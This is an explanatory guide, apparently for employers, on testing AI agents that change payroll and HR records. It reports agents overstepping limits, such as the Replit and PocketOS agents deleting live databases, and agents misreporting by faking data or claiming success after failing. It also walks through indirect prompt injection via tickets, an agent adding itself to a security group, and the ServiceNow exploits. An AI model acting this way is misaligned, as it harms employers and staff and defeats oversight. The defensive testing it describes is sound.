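An employer can look for all these errors in a non-production copy of the HR system. The tester fills it with invented staff whose correct pay after the raise is already known, saves the full state, lets the agent run, saves the state again and compares the two. Agent-Diff is built around the same comparison. For each table it computes three sets:

```
added    = after − before
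deleted  = before − after
modified = pairs with the same record key but different contents
```

The task's author lists the changes that should appear. Any other change fails the test unless it affects only a field the author chose to ignore, such as a timestamp. For the raise, the list contains 80 new salaries and their effective date, in whatever form the HR system stores them.

Comparing the full state matters because a narrower check can pass a disastrous run. If the tester checks only that the 80 people in Support now earn $5,150, the program with the missing filter passes, even though it also set the other 1,120 employees' pay to $5,150.

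The copy should have the same business processes as the live system because, depending on the employer's configuration, a raise may also change a pension contribution or send a task to another department. *World of Workflows* (2026) hid such automatic workflows in a simulated company system and found that leading models struggled to track the resulting database changes. The ordinary reply to an API call shows little about these changes, which is another reason to compare tables rather than confirmations.

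| What to test | How to set it up on the copy | Sign of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Ask for a raise in a department that does not exist | Any salary changes |
| Retry | Let the pay change through, then block the confirmation | A salary of $5,304.50 |
| Pages | Put 80 people in a department when the API returns 50 at a time | 30 unchanged salaries |
| Effective date | Calculate both October and November pay | October pay above $5,000 |
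| Units | Include staff with hourly, monthly and annual rates | Any change other than 3% |
| Ambiguous names | Add an IT Support team and two employees with the same name | The agent guesses and does not ask |
| Refused change | Block the change for one employee | The agent reports all 80 as done |

For the retry test, the tester must block the reply, not the request. Blocking the request leaves the salary unchanged, so the retry does no harm and the test finds nothing. The test of a refused change follows a task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), in which a user asks the agent to record an authorisation for an employee and the system refuses. To report this correctly, the agent must say that the authorisation was not recorded.

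An agent may write a different program each time it does a task, so a clean test in October is some evidence about the agent but doesn't show that the program it writes in November will be correct. For a large change, it is safer to run one program on the copy, save it, and run that same file on the live system. The live data will still differ from the copy, so someone should compare the states again afterwards.

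### What agents score on business tasks

Researchers have run many such tests on simulated business systems. Benchmarks have graded agents by the final state of the system since tau-bench and TheAgentCompany in 2024. More recent ones also check for changes that should not have happened.

*Agent-Diff* is the closest match for generated code because its agents write and run code against replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) and *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans) both cover HR. In *AutomationBench*, agents have to find the right API operations among about 500, and often the relevant company policy too. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tests customer-service and sales work for Salesforce, and *Navital Gym* (2026) covers Indian payment, tax and form-filling tasks.

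| Benchmark | Tasks | Best share of tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Pysklo and colleagues, February 2026 | 224 | 76% (DeepSeek-v3.2) |
| *EnterpriseOps-Gym*, March 2026 | 1,150 | 37.4% at launch |
| Shepard and Salimans, April 2026 | More than 600, kept private | 9.9% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| The same benchmark, late November 2026 | 657, kept private | 56.32% overall, 43.33% in HR |
| Banerjee and colleagues, October 2026 | 555 | 83.60% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
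| *Navital Gym*, November 2026 | 321 | 98.1% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The range from 37% to 98% is due more to the tasks than to the models. Shepard and Salimans deliberately made their tasks harder with irrelevant data, misleading names and overriding policies. On separate, simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%. "Raise these 80 people to these figures" resembles the simple tasks. "Apply the approved raise" is harder if the agent has to work out from old emails which raise was approved and whether employees on probation get it.

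The benchmark score rose from 9.9% in April to 56.32% in November, so the April figure is out of date. HR was still the weakest of the six areas in November, according to Zapier, whose staff wrote the benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest HR score, 43.33%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 39.17%. Some of the progress on benchmarks like this may come from practice on similar tasks. In *AssetForge*, Liu, Tang and Chen (2026) trained a fairly small open model on 6,000 synthetic tasks in the same format, and its score on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 9.33% to 41.17%. That was level with the published result for Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger general model.

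The high score in *Navital Gym* is good evidence that the best models can follow clear written rules on forms and payments. However, it comes from one run per task, and the models may have been trained on public tasks like these. Navital Labs also sells private evaluations. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 63.9% of the same tasks, so an employer that switches to a cheaper model should repeat its tests.

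In payroll, a wrong change is usually more serious than an unfinished task, but a pass rate treats them the same. *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) separates them by counting guardrail violations, cases in which the agent broke something that was correct at the start, such as a rule about who should receive an email. Every model in the July run committed violations, from 0.46 per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 1.26 for Qwen3.7 Plus. Artificial Analysis' (2026) independent version of *EnterpriseOps-Gym* also checks for unintended side effects, across 164 database tables and 512 tools.

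Banerjee and colleagues give an example similar to the doubled raise. An agent charged a customer $15.50 twice. Its reply was right, and its actions and their order passed the benchmark's checks. Only the database check revealed the error, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. For the four systems they analysed this way, judging by replies alone overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

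Agents also report success when they have failed. In April, according to Shepard and Salimans, Claude Opus did this in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. Newer models may do better, but a message that "80 records changed" is not proof that the right 80 records changed.

Agents seem to do better with better information and fewer tools to choose from. The models in Agent-Diff passed 7 percentage points more tasks on average when they had documentation for the relevant API. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on *AutomationBench* rose from 9.6% with the general API to 14.3% with only the tools each task needed. *Powering ServiceNow’s EnterpriseOps-Gym*, by Turing, a contractor that supplied tasks for the benchmark, reports gains of 14 to 35 points when people wrote the plan. An employer could apply these findings to payroll by giving the agent a written procedure and a short list of operations.

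### One success is not twelve

An agent that handles a monthly payroll task has to get it right twelve times a year. If it has a 95% chance of success each month, and the runs are independent, its chance of a year without a failure is 0.95¹², or about 54%. To raise that to 90%, it would need a monthly success rate above 99.1%.

Treating each run as independent is a simplification. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.53% over three rounds of *CRM-Agent-Bench*. If the chance of passing had been the same for every task in every round, it would have passed about 63% of the tasks all three times. It actually passed 78.2%, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks, while it handled many others reliably. This helps an employer because a task on which the agent keeps failing will show up in testing. But an average score can't show whether the monthly raise is a task the agent handles reliably,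 which an employer can learn only by running that task repeatedly.

Testing an agent reliably takes more runs than most people would guess. An agent that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 20 tests in a row. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes about 300 clean runs. At $1.69 a task, the cost of the top-scoring model on Zapier's leaderboard, 300 runs would cost about $500, far less than most of the errors above would cost in a single month. A script can reset the copy and compare the results for each run.

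### The Replit deletion: an instruction without a permission behind it

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reported, based on his public posts, that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This happened during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to the live system.

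Lemkin also posted screenshots of the agent's messages. According to SFist (2025), the agent acknowledged in them that it had disregarded a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025).

Nobody had attacked the agent, and the instructions were clear. But the deletion succeeded, so the agent's access must still have allowed it. A limit outside the model, such as a read-only credential during the freeze, would have blocked the deletion whatever the model generated.

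The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a model produces such an explanation the same way it produces any other text, so it is poor evidence of the cause. The agent's statements about the damage were no more reliable. Lemkin said the agent fabricated reports and user data and claimed that recovery was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint that also reverses database changes. After a failure, someone should check the database and the vendor's recovery options directly rather than rely on the agent's account of either.

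### People and ordinary scripts make these errors too

All five errors can occur without a language model. A payroll clerk can paste monthly salaries into an annual column or upload the same spreadsheet twice, and a conventional script can ignore the second page of results as easily as generated code can. The Phoenix payroll system, which Canada's federal government introduced in 2016, involved no AI agent, yet it paid many public servants too much, too little or nothing. An agent that reads every record and checks its own work could well make fewer mistakes than a tired person at month-end.

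In *8 Sharp Wake Up Calls Reveal Why Lawless AI Fails*, an article for Workday, Scott insists that payroll leaves no room for "almost right". That is a reasonable aim but a poor basis for comparison, because existing payroll processes don't meet it either. The benchmark scores above don't show how agents compare with payroll staff, because they don't include staff results on the same tasks.

Once developers fix the paging error in an ordinary script, it stays fixed until someone edits the code, but an agent that writes a new program each month can make the mistake again. The agent also works faster than a clerk, who might stop on seeing a third salary of $429.

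An employer can calculate its current error rate by dividing the number of pay changes that needed correction in the past year by the total number its staff and scripts made. If 24 of 4,000 changes needed correction, for example, the rate was 0.6%. The employer can then have the agent make a sample of the same changes on a copy of the payroll system and compare the results. The sample should include the changes that went wrong, and the comparison should count dollars as well as records, because one missing filter can cost more than a year of typing errors.

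## Check whether other people's text can steer the agent

An agent takes its instructions from text, and much of the text in an HR system comes from people who aren't authorized to change pay. Prompt injection happens when an agent treats such text as an instruction. In direct injection, an employee uses the chat to persuade the agent to make a change. In indirect injection, someone writes an instruction into a CV, a support ticket or an expense note, and the agent reads it while working for someone else.

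Delegated access stops most of the harm from direct injection, because the HR system still rejects Tom's raise. Delegated access does much less against indirect injection. If Maria's agent reads a ticket that Tom wrote and acts on it, the HR system applies Maria's permissions, and the agent becomes a confused deputy even though nobody shared an account.

### An employee who talks the agent into a raise

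ServiceNow sells software that handles employees' requests to IT, HR and other departments. In 2025 its own team manipulated an agent meant for routine HR requests into changing employees' salaries. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) reports this second-hand, from an interview that ServiceNow's chief technology officer, Pat Casey, gave to Analytics India Magazine.

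Cross's article is inconsistent about the most important detail, the agent's access. Cross writes in the summary that the agent had read access to salary records, but in the main text that it could use a function that writes to the compensation database. The main text must be closer to the truth, because an agent with only read access can't change a salary, whatever it is told. According to Cross, the agent was not supposed to use the function, but nothing prevented it. The Replit agent's code freeze had the same weakness, since it was an instruction that permissions did not enforce.

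The article doesn't say which model the agent used, how many attempts the team needed, or whether the salaries were real. So the test shows that this can happen to a large vendor's HR agent, but not how easily.

The security company Tenable ran a similar experiment on a trip-booking agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The agent didn't tell the testers which actions it could perform when they first asked, but it gave them the full list when they reworded the question. It also leaked customers' credit card data during the experiment. An employer therefore shouldn't rely on staff not knowing what its agent can do.

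Direct injection can at least be traced to an employee's account, because it requires logging in. That helps deter Tom, but not a criminal who has stolen his password.

### Instructions in the material the agent reads

Suppose Maria's role also lets her correct employees' bank details, and she asks the agent to sort the open HR tickets from Support.

1. Someone has submitted a ticket with an ordinary question about holidays, followed by a sentence addressed to the agent that asks for a different bank account on an employee's record.
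2. The agent fetches the tickets, and their text joins Maria's request in the model's context.
3. The model treats the sentence as part of the job and calls the tool that changes bank details, or writes a program that does.
4. The HR system checks Maria's permissions and accepts the change.
5. The agent tells Maria that it has sorted the tickets. It may not mention the bank account.

Maria did nothing wrong, and the person who wrote the ticket didn't need access to the agent. Text like this can reach an HR agent through many channels.

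| Material | Who can write in it | Why the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| CVs and cover letters | Anyone, without a login | To summarise or screen applicants |
| HR tickets and emails | Employees, and outsiders if the address is public | To sort and answer them |
| Expense notes and receipts | Employees and their suppliers | To check claims against the policy |
| Free-text fields in HR records, such as comments or the reason for leave | Employees and managers | Often for no reason, because they arrive with the rest of the record |
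| Descriptions and results from an outside company's MCP server | That company | To choose and use its tools |

Free-text fields are probably the easiest to overlook, because people think of an HR record as data. Staff can also miss text that the agent reads. For example, a recruiter can't see white text on a white page of a CV, but software that extracts the CV's text still passes it to the model.

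The access inventory helps here, because an instruction in a field the agent never fetches cannot reach it. Employees cannot write a sentence in any of the fields that the 3% raise requires.

### Why a model can't reliably ignore them

Database programmers once had a similar problem. If a program pasted a user's text into a database command, the text could change the command. The standard remedy is to send the two separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. If an employee's surname looked like an order to delete the payroll table, the database would store it as a surname.

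A language model has no separate channel of this kind. The developer's instructions, Maria's request, the tool descriptions and the tickets all reach it as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the developer's and user's instructions more weight than text from a document. This helps, but the model has only learned a tendency, and no fixed rule in the software keeps a sentence in a ticket from affecting what the model writes next.

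Spotting every instruction in a document wouldn't be enough in HR, because the agent often has to follow those instructions. The request "Apply the approved raise" may refer to a memo that says the raise is 3%, starts on 1 November and excludes staff on probation. The agent must act on that memo but ignore the same sentences in a ticket. The difference is who wrote them and whether that person may decide on pay, which the agent can't determine from the wording.

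A filter for suspicious text has the same problem. Many legitimate tickets are requests to change a bank account, so a fraudulent one need not contain anything unusual. The filter can catch text telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions, but not a plausible request from the wrong person.

### What generated code adds

If an injected instruction asks for all 1,200 bank accounts, an agent with a fixed set of actions must keep following it through 1,200 calls, which gives a person or a call limit a chance to stop it. An agent that writes code needs to follow the instruction only once, because its program can loop over every record.

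Generated code can also reduce the exposure, because the model never reads an instruction in a record that stays in the execution environment. An employer loses this protection when the program prints whole records or has a model classify or summarise their text, as it must to sort tickets.

A model may also paste text from a record into the source code of the program it writes. If it gets the quotation marks wrong, part of that text can run as code. The remedy is the same as for SQL injection. The program should read the text as a value at run time, and its source code should never contain it.

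### What ServiceNow fixed and what it called intended

Security researchers have examined ServiceNow's agents unusually closely, so their findings show what a large employer may face. ServiceNow holds HR requests and can change records as a payroll system can, though it is not mainly a payroll system.

The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, had found an indirect injection in Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product. By default, its agents could discover one another and pass on work, so an agent that read planted text could recruit a more powerful agent to copy data, change records or gain further permissions. AppOmni said this worked even with protection features on. Costello said it wasn't a bug in the AI but "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options".

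ServiceNow agreed that the system worked as intended. It clarified the risks in its documentation but did not change the product, according to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*. Customers are therefore responsible for the settings. AppOmni advises them to require a person's confirmation before privileged agents act, to disable the setting that overrides this requirement, and to keep agents with different duties in separate teams.

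ServiceNow did fix a second finding of Costello's, CVE-2025-12420 (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities). AppOmni named it BodySnatcher. It combined several weaknesses:

- The connection for outside agents used one secret, and that secret was the same for every ServiceNow customer.
- Anyone who had the secret could pose as an employee by giving that employee's email address, without a password or a second login step.
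- Requests over this connection could start any active agent that the supposed employee had permission to run, even one that the customer had never deployed to a chat channel.
- An example agent that came with the product could create records in any table, including the one that makes people administrators.

Costello used these weaknesses to create an administrator account for himself. The example agent asked for confirmation before each change, but he was still posing as the administrator and could send the confirmation too. A confirmation step protects very little if the answer comes through the same connection as the request.

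In BodySnatcher, the agent carried out a plain request from someone whom ServiceNow's software had wrongly identified, so it was not prompt injection in the usual sense. In its catalogue entry, as reproduced by GCVE, ServiceNow classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges" and lists no known exploitation. AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. By 30 October, ServiceNow had changed the credentials, removed the example agent and informed customers.

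AppOmni calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found, but the company sells a product to protect ServiceNow agents, which is a reason to treat the claim with some caution. But its warning seems sound. Costello told The Stack that customers who build similar agents can bring the weakness back, and that the vendor won't fix it for them.

ServiceNow published a different set of flaws in 2026. Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-0542* (2026) reproduces ServiceNow's notice of a flaw that could let an outsider without a login run code in the ServiceNow sandbox. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6875* (2026) reproduces the notice of a July flaw in the wider platform. Techzine reports that four more followed on 27 August, three of them critical. Lutra Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in GraphQL Composite Data API* (2026) describes one of the four, which let outsiders run code and change data.

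| Finding | What an attacker needs | What ServiceNow did |
|---|---|---|
| Agents recruiting agents, November 2025 | A way to plant text that an agent will read | Called it intended behaviour and revised the documentation |
| BodySnatcher, reported October 2025 | The shared secret and an employee's email address | Changed the secret, removed the example agent, released fixed versions |
| Flaws of February, July and August 2026 | Access to the vulnerable service, with no login | Released updates |

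Code injection doesn't depend on a model misreading anything, so a better model would not have prevented the flaws that several 2026 notices place in the "AI platform". Auditors can treat these like other software flaws and check whether the employer has installed the updates. ServiceNow updates the systems it hosts, but customers who run their own must install the updates themselves.

### What a payroll thief wants

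The ServiceNow cases are demonstrations, so payroll thefts committed without an HR agent give a better idea of what a criminal would do with one. On 9 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) described a group it calls Storm-2657, which breaks into employees' accounts and diverts their wages, mostly at American universities.

1. The thieves send an email about a campus illness, a misconduct report or a change in benefits, with a link to a false login page.
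2. The employee enters a password and, where the university requires one, a one-time code. The thieves use both at once.
3. They create a rule in the employee's mailbox that deletes or hides messages from Workday.
4. They register their own phone for future login codes.
5. They open Workday as the employee and replace the bank account. The next salary goes to them.

Microsoft says the attacks exploited no flaw in Workday. Since March 2025 it had seen 11 compromised accounts at three universities. The thieves used these accounts to send further emails to nearly 6,000 addresses at 25 universities. In one organisation, 500 people received such an email and about 10% reported it.

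If a thief redirected ten people's wages at the invented employer, up to $50,000 a month would go to the wrong accounts. The payroll would still total $6 million, so the comparison with the previous month, which can catch a missing filter, would not reveal the theft. The affected employees are the most likely to notice, and the mailbox rule is meant to delay that.

An agent that can change bank details would save the thieves most of this work. If the agent used delegated access, a stolen login would still let them redirect only that employee's pay, as it does today. If it used a shared service account with access to bank details, one login might be enough to redirect everyone's pay. The thieves might not need a login if they used indirect injection.

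Changes to bank details need stricter controls than changes to salaries. The employer knows who received a false raise and can ask them to repay it, but money sent to a thief's account is usually gone within days.

### How often injections succeed

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released AgentDojo, a widely used test of indirect injection, in 2024. It gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking software. Another 629 test cases add an attacker's instruction to the material the agent has to read. In the banking setting, for example, the agent may open a bill to pay it and find an instruction to send money somewhere else.

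AgentDojo uses a program to check the final state of the simulated software, much as *Agent-Diff* does to find the agent's own mistakes. It then reports how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and how often the attacker's goal is achieved. These scores need to be read together, because an agent that refused every request would block every attack but complete no tasks.

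A set of attacks like AgentDojo's soon becomes outdated because developers can train their models to resist attacks they have seen. Contests in which people keep inventing new attacks avoid this problem. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a contest in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it in the agent's final reply. They succeeded in 8,648 attempts (3.2%).

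Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the contest up to August 2026 and says that the security company Gray Swan runs them with the UK AI Security Institute and several large developers. The scenarios include unintended financial transactions. In a newer contest, participants attack finished agent products, which are closer to what an employer buys than a model on its own.

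Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports how often prompt injection attacks succeeded, by number of attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Attackers who could try 200 times eventually succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. In a set of coding tasks, they never succeeded. A model's injection rate therefore means little without the kind of work and the number of attempts, so an employer should ask its vendor for both.

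### Whether better models solve the problem

The case for waiting for better models is stronger than security companies tend to admit. In the contest, attacks in the same scenarios succeeded 17 times less often against the most resistant model than against the least resistant one. An employer can close much of that gap by choosing another model. False instructions can fool people too, as Storm-2657's victims show, and an HR clerk can change a bank account because of a forged email.

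But attackers can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (best model in the contest) | 4.9% | 39% | 139 |
| 3.2% (average of all attempts) | 28% | 96% | 22 |
| 8.5% (weakest model) | 59% | More than 99.9% | 8 |

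If the employer receives 5,000 job applications a year and one in a hundred contains an instruction to the agent, the agent will face 50 attempts a year and a hundred in two years. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is about 22%. Most of those applicants would presumably want an interview, but one of them could try to take somebody's wages.

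The formula is crude, and its estimates can be too high or too low. In some scenarios, every attempt fails. If each attempt on Claude Opus 4.6 had had the same 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would have succeeded in almost every scenario, not in 78.6% of them. Contest participants can also see what the agent did and improve their text, while someone who sends in a CV normally gets no such feedback.

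However, an attacker can reuse strategies across employers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* found attack strategies that worked for 21 of the 41 harmful behaviours and on models from several developers. An attacker can test such a strategy privately on a commercial model until it works, then send it to an employer whose agent uses the same model. The first attempt against that employer may have far more than a 0.5% chance of success.

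A better model reduces successful injections, probably by a lot, but nobody can say in advance by how much, because the next attack may be a new one. A limit on the agent's credential works however the attack is worded. If the agent can reach only the 80 people in Support, an injected loop changes at most 80 records instead of 1,200, whichever model wrote it. An employer should want both a better model and a limited credential, but it can verify only the limit.

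### Test it on the copy

The copy of the HR system that the employer uses to look for honest errors will also do for injection.

1. List every channel whose text reaches the model, and who can write in it.
2. In each one, place an instruction that would do no harm if the agent followed it, such as changing an invented employee's job title.
3. Give the agent an ordinary task that makes it read this material, with the same kind of login and credential it will have in live use.
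4. Compare the tables before and after, and look for any change outside the task.
5. Repeat the test with other wording and other tasks.

To test direct injection, someone with Tom's permissions should log in and try to persuade the agent to give them a raise. If the salary stays the same, the tester should find out why. If the HR system rejected the agent's call, the limit works. If the model never made the call, the test has shown only that it declined this time, and the tester should send the call directly to see whether the HR system accepts it.

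The employer learns more from the test when the agent fails. If the agent ignores all 300 test instructions, that suggests a failure rate below 1% for instructions of that kind, but a skilled attacker will write better ones than a payroll department. If the agent follows even a clumsy instruction, the employer should first remove the permission that let it make the change. Rewording the prompt may be enough to pass the same test again without stopping the next attacker.

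A clean test result also goes out of date. Cross reports that Casey advises treating changes to an agent's configuration like changes to production software, with version control, testing and formal approval. A new model, a revised prompt or an added tool is therefore a reason to repeat the test, as is a new free-text field in the HR records the agent reads.

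## Check whether the agent can extend its own permissions

The access inventory lists what the agent's credentials permit on the day someone compiles it. An agent can gain further access while it works, for example by using a password that somebody left in a file. Gaining permissions that nobody granted for the task is called privilege escalation. A prompt injection can trigger it, but it can also happen without an attacker, when an agent gets stuck on an ordinary task and finds a way around the obstacle.

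### The agent adds itself to a security group

Suppose the employer's agent has its own service account, which can change pay for employees in Support. The account can also edit security group membership, because the same agent sets up new hires. During the 3% raise, the HR system rejects one change because the employee has just moved to Finance. The agent adds its own account to the compensation administrators group and tries again, and the system accepts the change.

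In the first of these calls, the agent used a permission it already had for a purpose nobody intended. The HR system allowed the call because the account could edit groups. The pay change then relied on a permission the account had just gained. An auditor who compares the account's permissions before and after the run will find the new permission. That comparison won't reveal misuse of an existing permission, so the auditor also has to compare the agent's actions with its assigned task.

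The distinction is less firm than it looks. An account that can add itself to any group could always get whatever those groups open, so its real reach was the whole company from the first day, and an inventory that listed only "pay in Support" was wrong. To find the real reach, the auditor has to repeat one step until the list stops growing:

```
reach = permissions on the credential
repeat: reach = reach + everything an account with this reach can grant itself
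```

If an agent's permissions include everything it can grant itself, it gains none by adding itself to a group. This broader measure is safer for an inventory. Counting only the permissions the agent currently holds is more useful for reading logs, because an investigator needs to find when the group membership changed.

An agent can extend its own permissions if its account can assign roles, edit groups, change security policies or issue credentials. ServiceNow's BodySnatcher flaw depended on this kind of access. The clearest sign in the logs is a membership change that benefits the account that made it. An agent could also promote a second account that it can use, so any change an agent makes to security settings warrants an alert. The fix is to remove the permission and leave such changes to a person. If an agent must assign groups to new hires, administrators can restrict it to a few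 groups with little access and bar its own account from all of them.

### A credential left in a file

Agents that write code can usually read files, and files often contain working keys. PocketOS, a software company that serves car rental firms, lost its live database in April 2026 after an agent used a key it found in a file. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane.

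PocketOS was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The agent's rules prohibited guessing. They also prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them.

1. On Friday 24 April the agent was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it met a credential that didn't match.
2. It set out to solve this by deleting a volume, a storage area at the hosting company Railway.
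3. It looked for a token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to send Railway's API a single deletion command. The API asked for no confirmation.
5. The volume held the live database. Nine seconds later the data was gone, and so were the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He published his account before anyone had recovered the data, but days later both he and Railway said the data had been recovered, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

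According to Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, people who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while the API deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour window to the API and delayed the deletion of backups too.

Crane writes that every Railway token gives full control and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that the one involved had the widest scope, though he concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he lists restrict a program to one workspace, project or environment, but they don't seem to restrict which operations it can perform. A token for managing domains in the live environment might therefore still have been able to delete the database there.

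The written rules were weak in any case. The one Crane quotes covers git commands, and the agent used a web API. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, but this is no better as evidence than the Replit agent's explanation. Railway does confirm that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a live volume.

The PocketOS incident also shows why an auditor needs to check both for new uses of existing permissions and for growth in the agent's own authority. The token's permissions never changed, and the agent put one of them to a new use. But nobody had given the agent that token, so its own authority grew.

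In payroll, the same thing might happen with an old integration script that contains a payroll administrator's key. An agent that can read the file and reach the API can use the key. The logs would then show the key being used from a new network address or for new kinds of operations. The employer should give the sandbox only the files the task needs, keep credentials outside it, and revoke old keys. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which gives agents a predefined set of tools. Such a set limits an agent only if it has no other way to reach the system, and PocketOS's agent had a command line and a token on disk. His claim that the tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

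### An endpoint that checks nothing

Suppose that years ago a developer at the invented employer built an import service that takes a spreadsheet of pay changes and enters them under its own service account. Its endpoint, the address where its API accepts this kind of request, is open to any request from inside the company network. If the HR system rejects the agent's changes, the agent may find the import service in the internal documentation and write a program that sends them there instead, without needing a stolen key.

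Other endpoints check that a token is valid but not whether its holder is allowed to access the requested record. For instance, Tom is allowed to change his own bank account details. If the endpoint doesn't check that his token matches the employee number in the request, a program using his token can replace his number with a colleague's and redirect the colleague's pay.

Both weaknesses matter only if the agent's code can reach the endpoint. The HR system's log will probably show the import service and not the agent, so the sign to look for is an import outside the usual schedule. The sandbox's network log is more direct because it shows a connection the task didn't require. Developers should repair the endpoint, but blocking every address the agent doesn't need is quicker and also covers forgotten endpoints. A tester can check by calling each known write operation from inside the sandbox,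 first without a token and then with Tom's. Every call that would change someone else's record should fail.

### Code that the agent saves for later

Anthropic suggests adding a file of instructions to working code that an agent saves for reuse. This turns the code into a "skill" that the model can look up, and the agent collects more of these over time. Reusing tested code avoids new errors, but a later run may use it with different permissions.

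```
# Saved in October by the agent acting for Maria
def apply_support_raise(percent, date):
    for person in hr.find_workers():
        new_pay = round(person.monthly_pay * (1 + percent / 100), 2)
        hr.change_base_pay(person.id, new_pay, effective=date)
```

The function has no department filter. Maria's role covers only Support, so `find_workers` returns 80 people and the October raise is correct. Comparing the tables before and after will show no error. The following year, a payroll administrator asks for Support's next 3% raise, and the agent finds the saved function and runs it on all 1,200 staff. If the other 1,120 people still earn $5,000 on average, the mistake costs $168,000 a month.

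Saved code also makes a prompt injection last. An attacker who gets one line into a saved function needs to succeed only once, because later runs execute that line even if the agent never reads the injected prompt again.

The route exists wherever a folder survives from one run to the next and the agent can both write to it and run what it contains. A log should record a hash of every program that runs, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Warning signs include a hash that matches no approved version and a file written during another user's session. The employer can wipe the workspace after each run and keep approved functions in a folder the agent can only read. Reviewers should check whose permissions a function will run with before approving it, since the function above is harmless when Maria runs it.

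### Work passed to an agent with wider rights

AppOmni found that ServiceNow's agents could recruit one another by default. At the invented employer, an assistant that answers questions about holiday policy may have no access to pay records but still be able to message the payroll agent. If the payroll agent acts on those messages with its own permissions, the assistant can in effect change salaries.

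In the log, the payroll agent's change then has another agent's message as its trigger, and often no person's name at all. The fix is to let a request carry only the permissions that everyone in the chain shares:

```
allowed = user's permissions ∩ first agent's ∩ second agent's
```

If Tom asks the holiday assistant for a raise, the resulting permissions don't include changing pay, even if the payroll agent could do so when acting for someone else. Naming the whole chain in a token doesn't guarantee this, so the employer may have to apply the first agent's limits itself when it issues the token. If it can't, it should stop the two agents from communicating.

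### Rules that follow information from one tool to the next

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, propose a defence that covers messages between agents as well as injected text. They define privilege escalation broadly, as any tool call or message outside *T*, the smallest set of actions that fulfils a request. For the raise, *T* might hold one search and 80 pay changes. An unintended use of an existing permission therefore counts as escalation, just as gaining a new one does. A missing department filter would also count under this definition, but they assume that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that *T* is usually unknown in advance.

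They identify five kinds of escalation:

- a user who enters a malicious instruction
- an instruction hidden in a tool's result
- an instruction planted in a database that the agent searches for background
- an agent that tells another agent to act for it, as a confused deputy
- an untrusted agent, installed from outside, that takes unauthorised actions itself

Tests in a simulated smart home showed that three published defences could fail. One of these, CaMeL, sets the order of tool calls before the agent reads any outside text. The attack kept that order but changed the ID of the person being given access to the front door. The equivalent in payroll would be changing the bank account used in an otherwise correct operation.

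The SEAgent system uses mandatory access control, in which fixed rules determine which actions are allowed, regardless of what the model generates. The rules depend on labels that people attach beforehand.

| Label | Attached to | Values | Payroll example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Tools | Local, external, physical | The HR system's API is external |
| Action | Tools | Read, write, execute | `change_base_pay` writes |
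| Sensitivity | Tools | Low, moderate, high | `change_base_pay` is high, because it can cause financial loss |
| Privacy | Tool results, databases | General, personal | Salaries are personal |
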